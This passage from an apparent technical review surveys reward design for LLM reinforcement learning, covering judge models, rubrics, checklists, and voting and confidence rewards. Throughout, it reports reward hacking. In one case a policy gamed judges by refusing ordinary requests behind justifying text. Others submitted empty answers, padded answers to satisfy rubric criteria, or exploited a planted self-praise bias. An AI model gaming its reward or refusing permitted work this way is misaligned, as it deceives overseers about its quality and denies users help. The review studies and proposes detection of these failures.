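Training the judge on another model's answers gave slightly worse results than leaving it untrained, even though each trained judge had become more accurate on new answers from the model it learned from. That improvement apparently didn't carry over to the policy's answers. Training the judge on the starting policy's own answers added about 1.5 points. The untrained Qwen3-32B judge already produced most of the total 8.2-point gain, so the choice of judge mattered more than this extra training.

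The advantage over scalar reward models is smaller for open-ended requests. For these, Aggarwal and colleagues used a copy of the starting policy as the judge and had it compare answers in pairs. On hard prompts from ArenaHard, a benchmark of general requests, training with this judge raised the policy's win rate from 6.4% to 8.5%, while training with Athene lowered it to 4.3%. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, Athene did slightly better, with 15.8% against 14.7%. This result differs from the one in *Writing-Zero* and suggests that the particular reward model matters as well as its type.

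### How accurate does a judge need to be?

Yan and colleagues also used some of the judges from their benchmark to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with reference answers. Training with Qwen3-4B (92.0% accuracy) and GPT-OSS-20B (94.8%) brought significant gains. The weaker judges were Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (61.0%), and they report that training with weak judges may even make the policy worse. They don't give a cut-off for accuracy, and they tested too few judges to establish one. Random errors at these rates would only slow learning, so any real decline would suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

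Aggarwal and colleagues report a clearer case of harm. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other complex expressions. Each assessor had access to the reference answers. Before training, the policy averaged 13.31 on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks. Training with General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that its developers had fine-tuned to compare answers, lowered the average to 9.54. Training with a rule checker instead raised it from 13.31 to 16.30, and training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 31.80.

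On 168 difficult comparisons, General-verifier agreed with human labels 82.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95.2% of the time. Despite its 82.7% agreement, General-verifier did more harm as a judge than a rule checker that often rejects right answers. About 17% of the answers it accepted in this test were wrong. These false positives could plausibly explain the decline, although the paper doesn't trace the cause. The same judge caused no such decline on competition problems with mostly numerical answers, where the policy reached 29.93.

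High accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough either. Training with Skywork, the best public reward model on one leaderboard, raised the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's mathematics average only from 35.20 to 35.96. The *Writing-Zero* judge led to a more readable policy than the scalar reward model did, even though it picked the preferred answer in fewer pairs in both sets of writing samples (57.5% against 64.7% in one, 54.8% against 62.8% in the other). A policy in training keeps writing new answers, including kinds that a fixed test doesn't cover.

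Researchers also disagree about whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy matters more. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the judge needs a large lead. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, the policy's average fell to 37.79, from 38.84 with the untrained judge. The same training helped when the judge had 32 billion parameters. But a 32-billion-parameter judge is also more accurate in absolute terms, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

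Wang combined several policies with several judges to test whether the judge's lead over the policy determines how soon the policy learns to fool it. A 3-billion-parameter judge has a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge has over the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so if the lead were decisive, the smaller judge's policy should have taken at least as long to fool it. Instead, it did so about 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also accepted fewer new kinds of wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.69. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally rule out the lead as the explanation, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy.

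Size alone is a poor guide to a judge's robustness. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 37% to 85% of the difference between its starting value and 100%, depending on the model family.

### Does reasoning make a judge safer?

A generative judge writes text, usually reasoning followed by a verdict, while a discriminative judge outputs only a score or class. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds at grading mathematics answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, simple patterns fooled the generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while the discriminative ones stayed robust. In training, the policy exploited a fine-tuned generative judge, and the reward began to diverge from true correctness around step 450. The policy did not exploit a discriminative judge. Gupta and Joshi also cite studies in which judges approved empty answers and policies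 learned to submit them.

Scalar reward models are also discriminative, yet they did worse than generative judges in both *Writing-Zero* and RLLM. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding, but the tasks were different. Their judges checked mathematics answers against a known result, whereas the scalar reward models assessed whole answers without one. Gupta and Joshi also describe policies that exploited reward models meant for reasoning steps when trainers used those models to score complete answers. Leaving out the written reasoning removes one way to mislead a judge, but the score can still be wrong.

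*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning judges on general requests. It used the approach from 2022, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on these scores. Some learned to output the score directly, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the Qwen3 judges agreed with the gold judge (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies they trained.

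| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | The policy's gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |

All the policies eventually got nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in the gold score but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. The two judges with agreement near 86, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, led to opposite results, which is further evidence that agreement on a fixed test doesn't predict how training will go.

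A Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to raise its gold scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding the refusals with text that made them look appropriate. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. They changed the gold judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

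The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On creative-writing prompts from a version of ArenaHard, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5. So the gold score was no better a measure of quality than the training reward. The smaller judges may have picked up the gold judge's errors when they learned to imitate its reasoning. If so, an answer that one scored too highly would tend to get too high a score from the other. A second language model is therefore a weak safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and people still need to read a sample of the answers.

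### What a judge costs, and what it can't recognize

A fixed judge removes the need for a reference answer for each prompt, but it requires a capable model separate from the policy. Running that model takes a lot of compute because it has to assess every answer the policy writes. In a full run of about 120 hours, Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, so the judge alone took about 3,840 processor-hours. Aggarwal and colleagues used 128 H200 processors to train each of their 32-billion-parameter judges, before any policy training.

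Comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them separately. With eight answers to a prompt, a judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 56 comparisons instead of eight assessments. Liu and colleagues report that training with pairwise comparisons took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, pairwise comparison raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.1% to 43.9%. Assessing three answers at a time gave 42.0%, so more judging doesn't always improve results.

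Judging can be made to take less compute. Wang's judges didn't write any reasoning, so each assessment only needed the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A smaller judge also takes less compute, but Yan and colleagues' results show how much less accurate it can be. Huang and colleagues had the judge recheck only what a rule-based checker rejected, which also saves compute but again requires reference answers.

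More computing power doesn't help if the judge can't recognize a better answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied judges on mathematics, knowledge and language problems with objective answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are apparently harder to spot. The judge also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A policy that learned to solve hard problems would therefore often get no reward for it.

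These figures come from comparing different models' answers. Wang instead followed policies through training and found that the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate of accepting the smaller policy's wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%. That policy hadn't become better at mathematics, so its answers must have become more convincing for some other reason. A judge can therefore lose accuracy when the policy becomes more capable or when it only learns what the judge accepts.

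Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that selecting answers with a judge can raise accuracy only to the accuracy of the answers the judge scores highest. If 80% of those answers are right, generating more and keeping only the ones with the highest score can't raise accuracy above 80%, because the right and wrong answers that remain have the same score. Training can do even worse, since it may teach the policy to write those wrong answers more often.

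## What do rubrics add, and who writes them?

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole answer has to decide what matters and weigh everything at once. With a rubric, someone has already listed what matters, so the judge only has to answer a series of smaller questions. Training can then go wrong if the judge answers a question incorrectly or the rubric leaves out something important.

### From criteria to a reward

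In Rubrics as Rewards, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A pitfall is a mistake to avoid, worded so that an answer meets the criterion by avoiding it. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the judge's verdict $c_j$ is 1 or 0, the reward for answer $\hat y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

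Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They set the weights to 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets all but the Important one, the reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.76. Missing only the Essential criterion would give 0.66, and missing only the Optional one would give 0.90.

With implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria and their labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat one serious failure as decisive. But a rating of 7 doesn't show which criteria the answer failed. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with implicit aggregation and found that fixed weights can be brittle.

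Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. When a rubric has more criteria, a language model usually grades the answer instead of a program that checks for a match, and the answer can earn part of the reward.

An answer can earn partial credit on a rubric even if its advice is dangerous. The rubric for the patient with severe acidosis has two Essential criteria, three Important, one Optional and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose an answer correctly calculates the full correction of 780 mEq but recommends giving all of it in the first four hours, instead of the safe 150 mEq. It still meets the criteria for using the formula, interpreting the base deficit and using the patient's data, so it earns 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38. Another criterion requires the calculation steps followed by the adjusted dose. A lenient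 judge that accepts the steps alone would raise the reward to 0.51. If the other answers in the group are vague and score lower, GRPO makes the dangerous answer more likely.

### Do written criteria help?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric methods in this comparison used implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score |
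|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the answer directly | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the answer against a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without references | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote with references | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to direct rating, and giving it a rubric written without a reference added 8.1. A rubric written from the reference added 12.0, less than the sum of those two gains. The benefits of references and rubrics therefore overlap, probably because the judge can learn from either what a good answer contains.

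The table doesn't support the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method is significantly better than rating against a reference, because the gap is only 0.3 points and is reported without margins of error. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of almost 1 point. Different training runs add more variation. Two results in the paper that seem to come from the same setup, with o3-mini writing full rubrics from reference answers, differ by 1.3 points (35.9% and 37.2%).

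Similar runs differed by 1.3 points, which also makes it hard to rank models above physicians as rubric writers. Physicians also wrote the test's criteria, so training on their rubrics might have given the policy an advantage, but none is visible. Access to a reference answer has a clearer effect. The policy scored 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers.

The weights mattered less than the number of criteria. The full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In their main comparison, Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for every prompt, with criteria such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

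A reference answer doesn't guarantee a good rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying ethanol. The model that wrote the rubric produced seven criteria, so most of them come from the question and the model's assumptions about a good answer. One criterion, labeled "Important", requires the policy to explain how immulcifiers work.

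### Less noise, more partial credit

When a judge scores an answer against a checklist, its mistakes on individual criteria can partly average out. But averaging also rewards answers that fail a requirement. Dash and colleagues study this trade-off in Soft-RLVR, where a separate judge checks each criterion and all criteria have equal weight.

They assume that the ideal reward is 1 if an answer meets all $K$ criteria and 0 otherwise. The judge has false positive and false negative rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ when it gives one verdict on the whole answer, and $\rho'^+$ and $\rho'^-$ when it judges a single criterion. As before, $J'=1-\rho'^+-\rho'^-$ measures how much of the signal remains despite the errors, now on single criteria.

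For a wrong answer, the ideal reward is 0. A single verdict is 1 with probability $\rho^+$, so its expected squared error is also $\rho^+$. If the answer meets a share $\Delta$ of the criteria, the checklist score averages $\rho'^+ + J'\Delta$. When the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the score's variance is at most $1/(4K)$, so its expected squared error is at most $(\rho'^+ + J'\Delta)^2 + 1/(4K)$.

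The theorem follows from this comparison. With independent errors, the checklist gives an update at least as close to the ideal one, in expected squared distance, if either of these conditions holds:

- The answer meets every criterion, and $\rho'^- \le \rho^-$.
- The answer fails at least one criterion, and

$$\big(\rho'^+ + J'\Delta\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\ \le\ \rho^+$$

Dash and colleagues measured the error rates of GPT-OSS-20B on the starting policy's answers. Its false positive rate was 33.8% on whole answers and 28.3% on single criteria. Its false negative rate was 52.3% on whole answers and 12.7% on single criteria. The single-criterion rates give a $J'$ of 0.59. If an answer meets two of a checklist's six criteria, the left side of the condition is $(0.283+0.59\times 2/6)^2+1/24$, or 0.27. This is below 0.34, so the checklist gives the better update. If the answer meets five of the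 six, the left side is 0.64 and the condition fails.

A checklist that fails this condition isn't always worse, because $1/(4K)$ is only an upper limit on the variance. But for the answer that meets five criteria, the squared average alone is 0.60, so the checklist is worse under these assumptions. A longer checklist wouldn't help if the share of criteria met stayed the same. The checklist does best on fully correct answers, where its expected squared error is about 0.03, compared with 0.52 for a single verdict.

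The paper also reports that 81.5% of the policy's answers satisfy a similar condition on the average error alone. With GPT-OSS-20B's error rates, a wrong answer satisfies that condition only if $\Delta$ is at most about 0.09. Nearly all of the 81.5% must therefore be answers that meet every constraint or none, to which partial credit does not apply.

The theorem also assumes the same baseline for every kind of reward. Under GRPO, undeserved partial credit cancels out when every answer in a group receives the same amount, so the harm comes from differences in partial credit between failing answers.

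### How much do the checklist and the judge matter?

Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 56,339 prompts with constraints that code can check, but used only verdicts from language-model judges as rewards. The model's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training with the exact checker reached 88.9%, so training with the judges achieved about 70% of the gain from exact checking. Supervised training on GPT-OSS-120B's answers reached 81.9% and lowered the MATH-500 score by 4 points, while training with the judges raised it by 2.0 and 2.6 points.

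They then varied the checklist and the judge separately, in shorter runs of 200 steps:

| Who wrote the checklist | Starting policy as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Not reported | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.83% | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| True constraints from the dataset | Not reported | 85.90% | 86.58% |

Training with the exact checker reached 87.20% in the same number of steps, 4.8 points higher than training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Replacing the checklists with the true constraints recovered 3.5 of these points, and replacing the judge's verdicts with exact checks recovered the other 1.3. Once the judge was reasonably good, mistakes in the checklist lowered the score more than mistakes in the verdicts.

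A better judge also partly made up for a poor checklist. The gap between the starting policy's checklists and DeepSeek-R1's shrank from 7.3 points with GPT-OSS-20B as judge to 3.0 with GPT-OSS-120B. Perhaps the larger model interprets badly worded criteria more sensibly. With the starting policy as judge, even DeepSeek-R1's checklists brought no gain.

The checklist's advantage over a single verdict also depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy scored 84.2% after 500 steps with a checklist and 80.8% with a single verdict. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 85.0% with a checklist and 85.6% without. This fits the prediction that checklists help most when single verdicts are noisy.

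But single verdicts worked better than expected from their measured error rates. Training on GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts on whole answers raised IFEval by almost 7 points, even though their error rates give a $J$ of only 0.14. Dash and colleagues point out that some of the apparent errors were disagreements about the task. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, code can check that the answer lists two items, but a judge might reject *1984* as political fiction. That rejection counts as a false negative, although it could be a useful verdict.

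These results come from one model and from constraints that divide neatly into separate checks, which the quality of a poem may not.

### Rubrics from sample answers

A rubric writer can work from the prompt alone or also see some candidate answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two methods on InFoBench instructions, using GPT-4o to judge the checklists without knowing how they were written. GPT-4o found that checklists written from the prompt alone read more naturally, but those written with candidate answers were more objective, more likely to cover only one requirement per criterion, and better overall. Objective criteria that cover one requirement each are easier to check, which should reduce false positives.

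According to Gunjal and colleagues, this work used checklists for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. People can read a checklist and correct it, whereas a reward model's standards are hidden in its weights. Using a checklist didn't prevent reward hacking. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself.

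Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, use the policy's own answers as the source of the rubric:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the starting policy reads them and combines them into one new answer, which serves as the reference.
3. The frozen copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe this reference.
4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against each criterion, and the reward is the share met.

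For a question about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might be that the answer acknowledges the symptoms, suggests changes in diet and exercise, recommends seeing a doctor, avoids a definite diagnosis and has a suitable tone. An answer that gives a definite diagnosis but meets the other four criteria gets 4/5.

Combining answers can produce a better answer than any one of them, because they may contain different mistakes. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B's combined answers were right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for majority voting. With only one earlier answer as input, the model's new answer was right 80% of the time, so the gain doesn't come just from trying again. On about 1% of the questions, the combined answer was right even though all eight original answers were wrong.

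On HealthBench, the method improved three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters by up to 30% relative to their starting scores. The policies' own rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the three policies. For all three, they worked better than asking GPT-4o whether an answer matched the combined answer. Training on the rubrics also beat supervised training on the combined answers, with scores of 0.38 and 0.28 respectively for Llama-3.1-8B.

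The method needs no human reference answers, but it relies on GPT-4o, which is much stronger than the policies. GPT-4o also scored the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts. The same concern applies to Rubrics as Rewards, where GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the policies in the main comparison.

The rubric also depends on what the eight answers contain. If they all omit the same warning, the combined answer will probably omit it too, so the rubric will have no criterion for it. Jayalath and colleagues found that improvement levels off once the policy's answers become similar, because little is left to combine.

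### Can a small judge use a rubric?

Rubrics make judging easier for small models. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made a worse version of each, and had judges of different sizes rate both. Every judge preferred the approved answer more often with the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. In training with Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, rubrics raised the score by 4.7 points. The paper also claims that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the evidence is slight. Scores across judges spanned 3.4 points without rubrics (22.0% to 25.4%) and 2.9 points with them (25.0% to 27.9%).

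A judge can tell an approved answer from a damaged copy more easily than it can check every criterion for a policy that is learning what the judge accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter policy before training.

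| Judge | Agrees: medical | Agrees: science | Wrongly accepts: medical | Wrongly accepts: science | Wrongly rejects: medical | Wrongly rejects: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
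| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls the errors false positive and false negative rates, but in each domain the two rates and the agreement add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The two error rates must therefore be shares of all verdicts, and the false positive rate as defined earlier is higher. For example, if an answer really meets 30% of the criteria, wrongly accepting 37.1% of all criteria means accepting 53% of the unmet ones.

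GPT-OSS-20B is almost as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B, which fits the small difference between them in Soft-RLVR. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but is far less accurate.

### When the judge approves what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the policy on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to approve and measured the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected. Because all three must agree, this is a cautious estimate of how much of the new reward is undeserved.

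With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

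The 53,447 mistakes fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the judge approved a criterion with several parts although the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or never said. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same for both models.

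Better-written rubrics might prevent some of these errors. Dash and colleagues give "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" as an example of a bad criterion, because it combines two requirements. Splitting it would stop a judge from approving both requirements when the answer meets only one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a stronger judge. They have the policy write ten answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to do what the rubric asks, the average log-probability per token without the rubric moves closer to the one with it. The difference between the two closely followed the stronger models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of when those scores peaked.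 The training judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to a rubric judge. Answers with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, got a bonus of 0.5. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight combinations of bias and task, and it exploited the bonus in six.

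On instruction-following prompts, this began at step 116 for the favored words, step 301 for a required format and step 478 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers, so ordinary improvement made them more frequent, while self-praise was more common in failed ones. The format also spread more slowly after the policy found it, probably because it could produce the format only 66% of the time even when instructed to.

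Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without it raised the score to 33.3. But on ArenaHard, the policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without it, so a general benchmark with a language-model judge can fail to show the damage. A bonus of 0.5 is large, because Wang and colleagues count a normal score above 0.5 as success, and the biases of real judges may take longer to have such effects.

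*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a shortcut less reliable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with one another. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. A variant therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together.

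GPT-4o-mini judged the policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them separately. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on these prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peaks hardly changed. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

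### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three stronger models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against its starting version. Using the rubrics, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the starting version on 78.4%.

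On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The science policy came closer to matching its starting version but won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A policy can satisfy many "include this" criteria by adding text, and a false statement barely lowers its reward if no criterion covers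 it.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational and that they trained each policy only once. The judges without rubrics are also language models, which could share blind spots. But language-model judges often favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is harder to attribute to bias.

This also limits what HealthBench can show about rubric training. About 76% of the weight in its rubrics goes to criteria for including content, so a policy can improve its score while writing longer and less accurate answers. The medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved on HealthBench, even though the stronger models preferred its starting version. The gains reported for Rubrics as Rewards and Compute as Teacher come largely from HealthBench, so they could hide a similar decline.

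Dropping criteria at random can't add a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing targeted negative criteria, different weights, or rubrics that change as the policy learns. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used negative criteria, called pitfalls, and removing them didn't change the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues think this may be because writing a useful pitfall means predicting the policy's most common or serious mistakes, which is easier after seeing the answers it writes during training.

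## Can agreement or confidence replace the answer key?

Rubric methods usually need a capable model to write or apply the criteria. Some methods do without one by computing the reward from the policy's own answers and probabilities. They assume that the policy is more likely to be right when its answers to the same question agree, or when it is confident in one. This is often true at the start of training, but training on the reward can make it false.

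### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a policy on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then test it on the same questions. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and counts how often each one occurs.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as the reference answer. It doesn't need more than half of the votes.
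4. The software keeps 32 of the 64 answers, gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, and updates the policy with GRPO.

The policy votes again each time a question comes up, so the pseudo-label can change during training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it nearly matched the score from training on the test's true answers. On GPQA its score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model had trained on these test questions, but it also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

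### Right rewards from wrong labels

At the start of the AIME run, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and the policy's ten answers are 7, 7, 12, 3, 5, 9, 20, 31, 44 and 60. The vote picks 7 as the label, so both 7s wrongly get a 1 and the 12 wrongly gets a 0. The other seven answers are also wrong and correctly get a 0, so 70% of the rewards are right although the label is wrong, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

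If a share $m$ of the answers match a wrong label and a share $c$ are correct, then $1-m-c$ of the rewards are right. For 92% of all rewards to be right when 37% of the labels are, $m+c$ has to average about 13% on the mislabelled problems. That is plausible, because the policy's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

The 92% overstates how good the reward is, though. A program that gave every answer a 0 would be right about 87% of the time, because the policy solved only 12.9% of the problems. And GRPO learns from the differences between rewards, which in the example favor the wrong answer. Each 7 gets an advantage of +2, and every other answer, including the 12, gets −0.5.

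So the useful signal has to come from the problems where the vote is right. These problems may also produce larger updates, if right answers tend to win by more votes than wrong ones. The factor $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which sets the size of an update, is 0.24 when $k = 2$ of $G = 32$ answers match the label and 0.5 when 16 do.

Training on labels chosen by vote can also raise a policy's average accuracy above what the starting policy achieved by voting. In a run on AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended more than 20 points above that level. The vote also became more accurate during training, so the labels improved along with the policy.

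### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer:

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is the answer, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The score doesn't depend directly on which token the policy then writes.

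Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards:

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

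Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics and better on code. The gains in mathematics came within the first ten steps, when the policy reached 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, a little above its final scores. A policy can't learn much new mathematics in ten steps, so training probably made it more reliable at using abilities it already had.

Entropy rewards use the same idea with different formulas. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain, so these methods reward low entropy. He et al. distinguish a token-level version, which averages the entropy over all positions, from a "trajectory-level" version, which averages the log-probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote. A related method, RLSC, uses the probability of the whole answer.

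*Genius* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence to score single reasoning steps. The policy proposes eight possible next steps and writes a continuation after each. Each step's score is the average log-probability of its continuation. *Genius* pairs the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with another sampled from the rest. The policy learns from these pairs with a preference loss instead of GRPO. The loss penalizes the other response less if its latest step raised the score by more than the preferred response's step did, because the preference is then doubtful.

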